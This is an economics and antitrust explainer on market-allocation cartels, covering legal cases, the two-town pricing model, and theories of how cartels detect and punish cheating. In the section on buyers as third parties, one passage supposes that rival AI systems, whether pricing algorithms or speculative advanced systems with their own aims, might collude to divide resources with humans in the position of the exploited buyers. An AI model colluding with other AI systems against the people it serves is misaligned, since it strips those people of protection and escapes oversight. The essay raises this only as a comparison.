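# Market-Allocation Cartels and the Division of a Third Party by Rivals

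## What does it mean for rivals to divide a market?

A cartel is a group of competitors who remain separate companies but agree to limit competition among themselves. The European Commission (2008), which enforces competition law in the EU, described a cartel in a memo as an illegal secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, restrict supply or divide up markets. Secrecy and illegality became part of the idea only later, since much of Europe tolerated cartels before 1945 and a member could sue another for breaking the contract.

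Market allocation is an agreement among competitors to divide customers, territories or products among themselves, with each leaving the others' shares alone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summarizes the bargain as "I won't sell in your market if you don't sell in mine." Selling to a customer or in a territory allocated to another member is called poaching.

### Ways to draw the line

The simplest way for rivals to divide a market is by geography. For example, the FTC uncovered an agreement between two chemical companies that one would stay out of North America if the other stayed out of Japan.

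Firms can also divide buyers by type, regardless of location. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Informed Purchaser Defining Market Allocation*, a guide for public purchasing officers, gives a hypothetical example in which Company A bids only for food contracts with colleges and Company B bids only for those with primary and secondary schools.

Division by product is less obvious, because the rivals may go on serving the same people. Florida Cancer Specialists, a large oncology group, admitted to such an arrangement in three counties of Southwest Florida. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leading Cancer Treatment Center Admits to Antitrust Crime*, it provided chemotherapy and a competing group provided radiation, from as early as 1999 until at least 2016. Patients who needed both treatments went to both groups, but had very little choice of provider for either treatment. Florida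 Cancer Specialists agreed to pay a $100 million penalty, the statutory maximum.

Where buyers ask for bids, cartel members can take turns winning, a practice called bid rotation. Suppose a county puts out a road contract every spring and three paving firms could do the work. This year the first firm bids low and the other two bid too high to win, and next year the second firm bids low. The county receives three bids each time, but only one is a real offer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, a primer for the public, notes that the turns may depend on the size of the contracts, so that each firm gets a share of the work that matches its own size. American prosecutors classify rotation as bid rigging rather than market allocation, but economically it is the same idea, with firms dividing a series of contracts instead of territories.

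A cartel member can turn away a buyer allocated to another member by quoting a deliberately high price instead of openly refusing to sell, as the same primer points out. The buyer then goes back to the allocated seller believing that he has shopped around.

### Two firms and two towns

A small example shows what the firms gain. There are two towns, one in the north and one in the south, and two firms that sell the same product. The number of units sold in each town per period is 100 minus the price, so buyers take 70 units at a price of 30 and 10 units at a price of 90. Each unit costs either firm 20 to make and deliver in either town. There are no other costs or sellers, and buyers do not shop in the other town.

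Suppose first that both firms sell in both towns, and buyers go to whichever is cheaper. If the northern firm charges 50, the southern firm can charge 49 and take every sale in town, so the northern firm's best response is to charge 48. Repeated undercutting like this is called a price war, which a cartel can also use to punish poaching. Neither firm will charge less than 20, because it would lose money on each unit, but at any price above 20 each firm can gain by charging slightly less than the other. The price therefore falls to 20, where buyers in each town take 80 units and neither firm makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

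Now the firms agree that one keeps the north and the other the south. Each is alone in its town and can pick the price that suits it best. Its profit is the margin on each unit times the number of units:

profit = (price − 20) × (100 − price)

A higher price raises the first bracket and shrinks the second. Multiplying them out gives −price² + 120 × price − 2,000. The slope of that curve is 120 − 2 × price, which is zero at a price of 60, where profit peaks. At 60 the firm sells 40 units with a margin of 40 on each, and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. Profit falls to 1,599 at a price of 59 (39 × 41) or 61 (41 × 39).

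The agreement raises each firm's profit from zero to 1,600 per period without improving the product or lowering the cost of making it. In real markets, profits rarely fall as low as in the first case or rise as high as in the second, because firms have different costs, products differ slightly, and some buyers travel. The example therefore exaggerates how much firms gain from dividing a market, but they generally do gain.

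### Price fixing, mergers and honest specialisation

Three other situations can leave the two towns with the same price of 60, and it is easy to confuse them with market allocation.

| What the firms do | Price in each town | Units sold in each town | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in both towns | 20 | 80 | 0 for each firm |
| Take one town each | 60 | 40 | 1,600 for each firm |
| Fix a price of 60 and share the sales equally in both towns | 60 | 40 | 1,600 for each firm |
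| Merge | 60 | 40 | 3,200 for the single owner |
| Stay at home, each for its own reasons | 60 | 40 | 1,600 for each firm |

Price fixing is an agreement about the price itself or a component of it, such as a discount or surcharge. The firms may all continue to sell everywhere. Under market allocation, they don't need to discuss prices, because a firm with no rival in its territory will charge a high price without an agreement to do so.

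BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) were the two main providers in Georgia of courses for the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, and competed hard there from 1977 to 1979. In 1980 HBJ licensed its material to BRG and promised to stay out of Georgia, while BRG promised to stay out of HBJ's markets elsewhere. BRG's price immediately rose from $150 to over $400, and students sued. The lower courts found the agreement lawful because they thought price fixing required an explicit agreement on prices, and market allocation required the firms to divide a market in which both had previously competed. The US Supreme Court rejected both views in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), reproduced on FindLaw, and held the agreement unlawful on its face. The agreement did more than allocate markets, though. HBJ also received $100 for every student BRG enrolled and 40% of revenues over $350, which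 gave it a direct interest in a high price, and the Court relied on that formula as well as on the price rise.

Dividing a market takes an agreement between separate firms, and a merger leaves only one. In July 2018 Delivery Hero, a German company, bought a minority stake in its Spanish rival Glovo. Both were among Europe's largest food delivery companies. According to the Commission's account in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million* (2025), over the next four years the two companies removed every overlap between their national markets, stayed out of each other's countries, and agreed which of them should enter countries where neither yet operated. They also exchanged confidential business information and agreed not to recruit each other's staff. In July 2022 Delivery Hero took sole control of Glovo. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission's probe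 concerned the period before that date. After the takeover, a single company decided which brand should serve which country.

One reason to fine two firms for doing in 2021 what one owner could do in 2023 is that a merger happens in the open, where an authority can examine it and perhaps block it. The Commission warned that market allocation cartels, by contrast, can lead to "hidden market consolidation". Incentives also differ, and this matters more for how cartels behave. An owner of both branches gains nothing when a sale simply moves from the northern branch to the southern one, but a cartel member gains by taking a sale from the other firm. The northern firm would like to have the southern firm's 1,600 as well as its own, and only the agreement, or fear of what would follow if it broke the agreement, keeps it out of the southern town.

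A promise not to compete is a milder case when it is part of the sale of a business. A baker who sells her shop, for example, may promise the buyer not to open another next door. The FTC notes that US courts have generally allowed such promises when they are limited in time and area and necessary to protect what the buyer paid for. The agency did stop a deal in which a dialysis clinic operator would have bought five clinics from a competitor and paid it to close three more, with a five-year promise not to open new ones nearby. That deal went beyond protecting a purchase, since part of the money was for closing a rival's clinics.

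Last, firms may specialise without any agreement. The northern firm may stay out of the south because its only lorry is busy, or because its manager has never thought of going. Buyers in the south then pay 60, just as they would under a cartel. Similarly, the Department of Justice primer says that a contractor with too much work may lawfully submit a bid it expects to lose, to stay on the buyer's list. The bid is an offence only if it is part of an agreement with a competitor. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a map of sales alone whether firms have colluded. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), written for police and other investigators, lists some better clues. A firm may suddenly stop selling in a territory or refer customers to a competitor, or one of its salespeople may remark that a certain customer "belongs" to someone else. These are reasons to investigate,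 but they may still have an innocent explanation.

### With and without a conversation

Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, the firms communicate, whether in person, by phone, in writing, or through someone else. In tacit collusion, they watch and respond to each other's moves without communicating. In the two towns, for example, the northern firm might raise its price in the south so far that it sells nothing there. The southern firm notices and does the same in the north a month later. Each understands that if it starts selling in the other's town again, its rival will do the same. Buyers pay 60, the same price they would pay under an explicit agreement.

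Under US law, rivals commit the crime of conspiracy as soon as they agree to divide a market, even if neither ever acts on the deal. An unsuccessful invitation to divide a market does not count as a conspiracy. In one case, the president of a paving company proposed a division to his largest competitor in highway crack sealing. His company would stop competing in Nebraska and South Dakota, and the competitor would stop bidding in Montana and Wyoming. He also suggested a sham transaction to cover the arrangement. Federal agents recorded his calls with a cooperating witness, in which he said that the two companies were each other's only real competition and that both would earn higher margins. Because his proposal did not lead to an agreement, he pleaded guilty to attempted monopolization instead of conspiracy.

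The agreement need not be written. Prosecutors must show a meeting of the minds, and the Department of Justice says they can do so with testimony or with circumstantial evidence such as telephone records and a pattern of bids. But firms that only observe and respond to one another independently generally commit no offence. Economists call both kinds of conduct collusion because they are interested in the price, but in court the same price of 60 may or may not be evidence of a crime.

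In the United States, plain agreements among competitors to divide territories or customers are "almost always illegal", according to the FTC. Individuals can face up to ten years in prison, and companies can face fines of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. In the EU, Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that "share markets or sources of supply", and makes them void. An agreement can be exempted only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.

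### The people on the other side of the line

A market-allocation agreement is made between rival firms, but it divides up buyers, who are a third party to it. Unlike the parties to an ordinary sale, who can each walk away, these buyers have no say in the agreement and often do not know it exists. In its questions and answers on cartels, in *EU-Kartelbeleid*, the Commission observes that customers "foot the bill" and that they may be companies too, which then become less competitive themselves. Governments that buy roads and school meals can also be victims. So can workers, when employers promise not to hire from one another, since the firms are then dividing the people they buy labour from.

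Economists measure how much buyers benefit by consumer surplus, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. When the price in a town rises from 20 to 60, consumer surplus falls by more than the firm gains. Some of the loss is money that passes from buyers to the firm. The rest, which no one receives, is surplus lost by people who would have paid 30 or 50 and now go without.

People compare market-allocation cartels with great powers that partition a weaker country because in both cases two strong parties make an agreement that affects an absent third. The powers could fight over the whole country, but both would suffer losses. Instead they agree on a line, each does as it likes on its own side, and the people who live there learn of it afterwards. Rival AI systems raise a similar worry, whether they are programs that set prices for competing shops or, much more speculatively,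 advanced systems with aims of their own that might lose less by dividing resources than by fighting over them, with humans in the position of the buyers. In each case, the agreement removes some protection that rivalry gave the third party. The comparison has obvious limits, including that a buyer who dislikes the price can keep his money, while a country under partition has no such choice.

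## Why divide customers instead of agreeing on a price, and how is cheating detected?

In the two towns, each firm earns 1,600 whether they fix a price of 60 and share the sales or take one town each, but cheating is easier to detect when they divide the towns. Suppose they have fixed the price, so that each sells 20 units in each town, and the northern firm quietly offers ten of its rival's buyers a price of 55. It earns 35 on each of the ten extra units, or 350. The southern firm sees that it has lost ten buyers, but they could have left for many reasons. If the firms had taken one town each, even a single sale by the northern firm in the south would have clearly broken the agreement.

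In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler assumed that firms in an oligopoly (a market with only a few sellers) want to collude, and asked why they so often fail. A member can earn more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it, so the members have to police one another, and how well they can do so depends on their information. If they detect price cuts slowly, they must either keep the price close to the competitive level, where cheating gains little, or collude only in the parts of the market they can watch. Stigler also warned that the historical record is biased toward conspiracies that collapsed through secret price cuts, because those that hold together are less likely to come to light.

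### Fixed shares and assigned buyers

A merger would remove the temptation to cheat, and a joint sales agency, through which all the members sell, would come close. Stigler set both aside in deference to American antitrust policy. For firms that remain separate, at least outwardly, he thought that fixing market shares was "probably the most efficient" way to combat secret price cuts. Suppose two firms are each entitled to half the sales in a town, and either must compensate the other if it sells more. A firm then benefits from extra sales only if the whole town buys more. The town's total profit is highest at a price of 60, so each firm's half is too, and neither gains by charging less. But the members must inspect each other's output, which is difficult for services, and the compensation payments and output records are evidence against them.

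Stigler considered assigning each buyer to a single seller "almost as efficient" as fixing market shares for preventing secret price cuts. A firm that cuts its price to a buyer it already supplies earns less on each sale and gains no new customers. Price cuts can still be profitable in the long run, however, if the buyers compete with each other. For example, if a refinery charges its petrol stations less, they can take drivers from stations supplied by another refinery and then order more petrol. Stigler thought this mattered only where the product makes up a large part of the buyer's costs, as petrol does for these stations.

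Assigning customers to sellers also has more practical drawbacks. One seller's customers may triple their purchases while another's cut theirs by half. This may cause resentment, and it raises the industry's costs because one plant is overloaded while another is half idle. Stigler called the method "simply impracticable" where buyers come and go quickly. The authorities can also see it easily. Stigler described it as an obvious violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and inferred that the law denied firms an efficient way to enforce a price agreement. He was too confident about this, as the providers of bar courses in Georgia and of cancer treatment in Florida divided their markets long after 1964.

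### What a secret discount risks

Firms that agree only on a price need some way to learn of secret discounts. Let p be the probability that a rival hears of any one discount. The chance that this discount stays secret is 1 − p, and if leaks are independent, the chance that n discounts all stay secret is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that a rival learns of at least one is therefore

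1 − (1 − p)^n

If each secret discount has an independent 1% chance of being discovered, a firm that gives ten has about a 10% chance of being caught at least once. That chance rises to 63.4% with 100 discounts and 99.996% with 1,000.

This makes small buyers easier to exploit. A firm that wants to sell 100 more units can offer a discount to one buyer who takes all 100, at a 1% risk of discovery, or to 100 buyers who take one each, at a 63% risk. It will prefer the large buyer, so small shops go on paying the cartel price while chain stores and factories negotiate discounts. Stigler quoted a US government survey of steel prices in 1939 that fits this pattern. One company, which bought over 2% of certain kinds of sheet steel, refused to tell the surveyors what it paid, for fear of breaking confidence with the mills, but did tell them how its prices had changed. One had gone up by nearly 50%,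 and the surveyors concluded that the company had been getting much larger discounts than smaller buyers.

Public bidding also helps cartels. A government buyer often opens sealed bids in public and announces each bidder's price, so every cartel member immediately learns whether another has undercut the agreed price. Stigler called this "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting" and predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who fully and correctly report the prices they are offered. The county that announces its road bids each spring would expose any paving firm that bid low out of turn. Cheating is harder to detect in private construction. A company may commission only one office building in decades, so the losing builders cannot compare its choice with an earlier one, and without open bids they cannot tell whether the winner cut its price.

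In most other markets, reports of prices are poor evidence of cheating. A firm accused of cheating will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate, and it may disguise the discount as other better terms. Buyers invent offers to see whether another seller will match them, and they stop mentioning real ones if disclosure ends the discount. Stigler therefore looked at customers instead of prices. A discount helps the cheat only if it wins business, so the other members can watch who buys from whom. His test of perfect collusion is that "no buyer changes sellers voluntarily". Price fixing that works perfectly looks much like market allocation, because every buyer stays with the same seller. An outsider cannot use the test to prove collusion, though, because buyers may also stay when every seller offers them the same competitive price.

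### Cheating or bad luck?

Some buyers change sellers even when nobody cheats, which makes cheating hard to detect. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, give an example with six colluding sellers and 60 buyers, each of whom rolls a die every week to choose a seller. A seller gets ten customers a week on average, but fewer than ten in about half of all weeks, and fewer than eight in about half of those. A seller who starts a price war after every bad week will ruin the cartel even if nobody is cheating, but waiting months to be sure gives a cheat months to profit.

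Stigler calculated how much business a cheating seller could take before a rival had good reason to suspect cheating. In an example with four sellers and 20 buyers of equal size, a buyer has a 95% chance of returning to the same seller for his next purchase. The fractions of a customer below are averages over many rounds of buying.

1. Each seller has five customers and loses 5% of them per round, or 0.25 of a customer. The standard deviation, a measure of how much this varies by chance, is 0.487. Stigler assumes that a seller becomes suspicious only when its losses exceed the average by one standard deviation, which makes 0.737.
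2. If the three rivals shared those 0.737 customers equally, each would get 0.246. This too varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.405, so the seller suspects a particular rival only if that rival takes more than 0.651.
3. An honest rival takes 0.083 on average, a third of 0.25. A cheat can therefore take a further 0.567 customers unnoticed, which is 11.3% of its average sales of five.

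The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of buyers and degrees of loyalty, still with four sellers:

| Chance that a buyer returns | 20 buyers | 100 buyers | 400 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 14.7% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.80 | 18.9% | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| 0.70 | 21.8% | 9.0% | 4.3% |

In a market of 400 buyers, a cheating firm that already has 100 customers can take about two more from a rival unnoticed, a gain of only 2.0%. Chance matters less when a firm has many customers, so cheating is easier to detect. When buyers are less loyal, a cheating firm can hide its gains in ordinary customer turnover, which is one reason for buyers to spread their orders among several suppliers.

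These percentages are the gain from one rival, but a cheat can take customers from every rival. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 0.90 chance of return, it can take 5.4% from each of nine rivals, or about 50% in total. If the nine pool their sales records, they can hold the total to less than 30%, although one of them may also be cheating. Cheating is harder to detect when it involves new buyers, because no seller notices losing them. Stigler found that once new buyers arrive at a rate of 10% or more, a cheat can gain more from them than from a rival's existing customers.

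Stigler chose one standard deviation as the point where suspicion begins to keep the arithmetic manageable. A stricter or looser standard would change every number in the table, though probably not the pattern. He admitted that his evidence from real markets did not strongly support his theory. For example, he found that discounts on steel were largest for the products whose prices varied most between buyers, as he would expect if poor information encourages cheating. But large discounts that go to only some buyers would make prices vary anyway.

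### Price wars that start though nobody cheated

Stigler said little about what cartel members do once they suspect cheating. Green and Porter (1984) modeled one possible response in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Each firm chooses its own output and sees the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price may result from a member producing too much or from weak demand. If the price falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms stop restricting output for a fixed period, and each produces whatever is most profitable for itself given the others' output. They then resume colluding.

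Suppose the price falls below the trigger because of weak demand. Every member can work out that nobody cheated, since the agreement makes cheating unprofitable, but they start the price war anyway. If they let the low price pass, a member could overproduce next time without risk, and the agreement would unravel. The members need a trigger and a length of punishment at which the greater risk of a price war exactly offsets the extra profit from producing slightly more. They lose profits in every war, so they may choose to produce more in normal times than a monopolist would, to make wars rarer or shorter.

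In an example from Green and Porter, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one price war a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. If Green and Porter are right, repeated price wars may be what keeps the cartel going. People had often taken such wars as a sign that collusion was failing and that the authorities did not need to step in.

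Firms that divide territories can avoid these price wars. Green and Porter point out that rivals would quickly and surely detect poaching and retaliate, so no firm would poach, and each would charge a monopoly price in its own territory. Economists can look for collusion by searching price data for sudden switches between high and low prices, but a stable division of territory may produce none.

### Making the firm that sold too much pay

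A price war hurts firms that kept to the agreement as much as the one that cheated, and under some conditions it does not even deter cheating. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, studied cartels whose members see how much each firm sells but not what it charges. This is common when the customers are factories that negotiate in private. Suppose two such firms agree to start a price war whenever either one has more than 70% of a month's sales. When both charge the agreed price, each has, say, a 10% chance of passing 70% by luck, so a war follows 20% of months. If one firm then cuts its price slightly, its own chance might rise to 11% while its rival's falls to 9%. The cheating firm gains sales, but the risk of war is still 20%.

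Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that in a market of this kind, punishments that treat all members alike cannot sustain any collusion, however patient the firms are. They assume that the firms are similar, that buyers purchase the same total amount at any price, and that customers shift gradually between firms as prices change. If total purchases respond only slightly to price, a little collusion can survive. The result may not hold where the smallest discount attracts every buyer, as in the two towns, because cheating then changes sales much more visibly.

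The remedy is for firms that sell too much to compensate those that sell too little. Suppose the firms in the two towns fix a price of 60, share the sales, and each pay the other 20 for every unit they sell. While each sells 20 units in a town, the payments cancel out and each firm earns 800 there. If one cuts its price to 59 and takes all 41 sales, it earns a margin of 39 on each unit but owes its rival 20, so it keeps 19 × 41 = 779, less than it earned at the agreed price. This deters cheating only if the firm actually pays, and in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model it does so because refusing would end the cartel for good.

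Real cartels have disguised such payments as ordinary trade. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes a cartel in citric acid, an ingredient of food and drink. A company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy from those below theirs the next. At a November 1991 meeting, members determined that Haarmann and Reimer needed to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). A cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, used a similar rule. Its members sent their sales figures to a manager at Ajinomoto, a Japanese producer, who drew up monthly "scorecards".

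Members report their own sales, so they can hide some of them. Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that firms can still have reason to report honestly if total demand is not too volatile. If everyone knows that buyers took 100,000 tons and the reports add up to 95,000, somebody has lied, and the cartel can punish its members without knowing who lied. When total demand is unpredictable, members can more easily blame a missing 5,000 tons on weak demand.

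Dividing customers looks attractive because it avoids this bookkeeping. Harrington and Skrzypacz observe in their earlier paper that a firm in such a cartel is not supposed to bid for another member's customers, so a sale to one of them is a perfect signal of cheating. They wonder why cartels use market shares at all. Stigler ranked market shares above dividing customers, but only if members could inspect output cheaply and redistribute the gains. Cartels may choose market shares partly because of the drawbacks he listed for dividing customers, and partly because a fixed division may leave a customer with a firm that has become the higher-cost supplier. Members may also disagree about which method to use. Ajinomoto and the Korean producer Sewon proposed exclusive territories for lysine, but ADM insisted on sales quotas and got its way.

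### Poaching that goes unpunished

Cartel members sometimes poach each other's customers and go unpunished, even when the poaching is easy to see. In a European cartel in nucleotides, which are used to flavour food, members complained from 1991 to 1996 that others were undercutting them. Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, found no evidence that the cartel punished anyone. It just set a new price each time and urged its members to respect it.

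Bernheim and Madsen model some poaching as part of a working cartel. Each of two firms can serve its home market more cheaply than its rival can, and must spend money to compete for customers in either market. The firms are patient enough to sustain some collusion, but not enough to stay out of each other's markets while charging the monopoly price. They aim for the monopoly price but also have a lower price floor, which they may or may not have discussed openly.

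In the two-town example, suppose the target price is 60 and the floor is 45. The northern firm often charges 60 at home, and the southern firm occasionally comes north and offers 55. Both firms tolerate such raids above the floor, so the northern firm doesn't retaliate if it loses a sale this way. It can protect itself by charging less, and at 45 it is sure to keep its customers, because a southern offer at 45 or below would start a price war.

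If both firms always stayed at home and charged the floor price of 45, each would want to raise its price, since it would have no competition at home and 45 is below the monopoly price. A higher price would make a raid more tempting, and the threat of a price war is only just enough to prevent raids at 45. Occasional raids give each firm a reason not to charge 60 all the time. In Bernheim and Madsen's model, the firms earn exactly what they would from dividing the market at the floor price without raids, while buyers pay more on average.

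Companies accused of collusion often argue in court that price cuts and stolen customers prove their cartel did not work, as ADM's defence did at the lysine trial. Bernheim and Madsen show that such evidence is consistent with a cartel that does raise prices, but not that this happened in lysine or nucleotides. Those cartels may have been weak, or their members may have retaliated in ways that left no record. The theory predicts that retaliation is less likely the higher the price at which a firm steals a customer. Testing this prediction could help settle the matter, but Bernheim and Madsen did not do so.

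### Why members may prefer to know less

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members know about each other, although economists from Stigler onwards generally assumed that cartels benefit when members know more. Members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed a calculator around the table, and each secretly added its own sales to the total. Every firm could then work out its own market share but nobody else's. Cartels in plasterboard and copper plumbing tubes gave their figures to an intermediary, who returned only totals. These cartels were probably not trying to stay within the law, because they were already plainly illegal.

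Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain this by separating three effects of information. It helps members detect cheating, helps the cartel adjust its prices to market conditions, and helps a member choose the best moment to cheat. The first two effects largely disappear when each firm keeps to its home market. A firm notices when a rival starts selling in its home market, even without seeing the rival's accounts, and it does not need to know about demand abroad to set its price at home. Sharing information would then mainly help a firm that wants to poach a rival's customers.

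Suppose strong and weak months are equally likely in the southern town, and a successful raid would bring the northern firm 3,000 in a strong month and 200 in a weak one. If the northern firm cannot tell which kind of month it is, it expects to gain 1,600 from a raid. If it sees the southern firm's recent sales, and strong months tend to follow one another, it can wait for a strong one and expect nearly 3,000. A punishment that deters a raid worth 1,600 may not deter one worth nearly 3,000. Both firms are therefore safer if neither knows the other's recent sales.

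The argument depends on poaching being easy to detect without shared data. Where members must rely on reported sales to catch a cheat, as in the lysine cartel, more information may still help them, and Sugaya and Wolitzky have shown elsewhere that full transparency is best for some cartels. Among European cases, they found several cartels that divided up home markets and exchanged only totals, but the statistical link between the two practices was weak. Still, the theory undermines a common defence of firms accused of collusion, which Wolitzky described to MIT News as the argument that they "weren't sharing so much information". That proves little if sharing less can make collusion easier.

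*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) extends the idea to bidding. It examines a detected cartel whose members, when they worried about cheating, kept the winning bid secret from the firms that were meant to lose. A firm that knows its rival will bid 100 can bid 99 and take the contract, but a firm that has to guess may cut its price, lose anyway, and still be caught cheating. The secrecy works best if the chosen winner also varies its bid at random. The economists fitted their model to the cartel's bids and estimated that this may raise profits by about 56%.

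*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) considers an intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm used by several competitors, that observes demand and decides how much to tell them. To maximize the firms' joint profits, the intermediary should report demand accurately when it is low but conceal exactly how high it is once it passes a certain level. The firms then cannot save their cheating for the times when undercutting each other would be most profitable, because they cannot tell when those times are.

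## When does respecting the boundary pay better than invading?

Firms that divide towns will soon notice an invasion, but the division holds only if the response costs the invader more than it gained. In the two towns, the northern firm can double its profit until the southern firm responds.

If the firms met only once, the northern firm would invade, because the other firm could not retaliate later. Economists therefore model cartels as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every period and can respond to earlier moves. For the boundary to hold, the game must have no known last period. If both firms knew that it ended after ten periods, they would both invade in the tenth. Neither would then have anything to lose by invading in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

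How much a firm fears retaliation depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now. The discount factor depends on the interest rate, how quickly rivals respond, and the chance that the business will not last. At an interest rate of 10% a year, it is about 0.99 if rivals respond within a month and 0.91 if they take a year. If there is also a one in five chance each year that the product becomes obsolete, the one-year figure falls to 0.73.

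### The stability condition

James Friedman, in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), analysed a simple punishment that much later work has used. Firms keep to a profitable arrangement until one of them breaks it, and then compete forever. The threat is believable because once both firms charge the competitive price, neither can gain by changing its price alone.

Let M be a firm's profit per period under the division, D the extra profit it makes in the one period when it invades, and W its profit per period in the price war that follows. The invader gains D once and loses M − W in every later period. The next period has a weight of δ, the one after that δ × δ, and so on, and these weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). Respecting the boundary pays at least as well as invading if

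D ≤ (M − W) × δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ D / (D + M − W)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, above which keeping to the agreement is more profitable than breaking it. At exactly that value, the two are equally profitable. Economists following Friedman use it to measure how easily firms can sustain collusion (Neubauer 1999).

When delivery to the other town costs nothing extra, D and M are both 1,600 and W is zero, so the critical discount factor is 1,600/3,200, or 0.5. Charging less than 60 would not help less patient firms sustain the division, because a lower price reduces the gain from invading and the profit from the division equally.

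With n identical firms and n towns, an invader can enter all the other towns at once, so D is (n − 1) × M. W is still zero, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (n − 1)M / ((n − 1)M + M) = 1 − 1/n

Three firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to respect the boundary, five need 0.80 and ten need 0.90. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, give the same threshold for n firms that fix a price and share every market. In this simple case, dividing the market makes cheating easier to detect but doesn't reduce the patience firms need.

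These thresholds are low compared with the discount factor of a healthy firm whose rivals respond within months, so they are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting whether a particular cartel will survive.

### Distance can make a division less stable

Suppose a firm pays an extra t, for transport or a tariff, on each unit it sells in the other town. If t = 10, an invader that charges just under 60 sells 40 units at a margin of 30, so D is 1,200. In a price war, the southern firm loses money if it sells in the north for less than 30, so the northern firm can charge just under 30 at home and sell 70 units at a margin of 10. W is therefore 700. M is still 1,600, and the critical discount factor is 1,200/(1,200 + 1,600 − 700) = 0.57.

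| Extra cost t | Gain from invading, D | Price-war profit, W | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 700 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 800 | 1,200 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,500 | 0.80 |

Surprisingly, firms that are far apart find it harder to leave each other alone. Distance makes invasion less profitable, but it weakens the punishment for invading even more, because it protects each firm at home during a price war. As t rises from 0 to 30, the gain from invading falls from 1,600 to 400, while the loss per period from a price war falls from 1,600 to 100.

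In this example the critical discount factor is 40/(80 − t), which reaches 0.98 at t = 39. But at t = 40, delivering a unit to the other town costs 60 in total, the same as the price there, so invading cannot be profitable and each firm stays at home however impatient it is.

### Does the surprise survive other assumptions?

In 1899 the president of the American Sugar Refining Company called the customs tariff the mother of all trusts, meaning that trade barriers help domestic firms collude. Bond and Syropoulos (2005), in *Is the Tariff the 'Mother of Trusts'?*, found that he was partly right. In their model, firms choose how much to send to each market, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. Economists call this Cournot competition. It is less intense than a price war because no firm can capture a whole market by charging slightly less.

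Bond and Syropoulos found that higher trade costs make a complete division easier to sustain when each country has one firm and the punishment is a permanent return to competition. The same holds for the firms in the two towns if they set quantities. At t = 10 the southern firm supplies 40 units at home, and an invader does best by bringing 15 more. The price falls to 45 and the invader earns 15 × 15 = 225. Permanent competition would leave each firm with 1,300 per period, 300 less than under the division, so the critical discount factor is 225/(225 + 300), or 0.43, compared with 0.69 at t = 0. Distance again reduces the gain from invading. It also softens the punishment, but this matters less here because competition between quantity-setters is never very harsh.

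Bond and Syropoulos (2008), in *Trade costs and multimarket collusion*, also found the opposite effect when trade costs are close to zero. Firms can then share both markets equally, which is easier to sustain than dividing them. In the two towns, this needs a discount factor of only 0.53, because a firm already selling in both places gains less by breaking the agreement and selling more. When transport costs are small but not zero, firms too impatient to sustain a full division may still ship identical goods into each other's markets, and cheaper transport then helps the cartel. In one simulation, the two countries were best off with transport costs at about 12% of the monopoly price. Bond and Syropoulos concluded that freer trade can make collusion easier and leave countries worse off.

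Firms can also support more profitable agreements by threatening a harsher punishment than ordinary competition, as Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s. The punishment is often a "stick and carrot", in which the firms fight a short, very costly price war and then collude again if everyone has taken part. Suppose that after an invasion at t = 10, both firms charge about 7 in both towns for one period, and buyers who see equal prices buy locally. Each firm loses about 1,200. If either refuses to take part, they repeat the punishment. With a discount factor of 0.43, the profits from colluding again are also worth about 1,200, so an invader is left with nothing, which is the harshest punishment possible because a firm can always stop selling.

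Under the harshest punishment, the condition becomes δ ≥ D/(D + M), and the surprising result disappears. Distance still reduces the temptation to invade, but it no longer protects the invader.

| Extra cost t | Setting prices, permanent price war | Setting prices, harshest punishment | Setting quantities, permanent competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
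| 20 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

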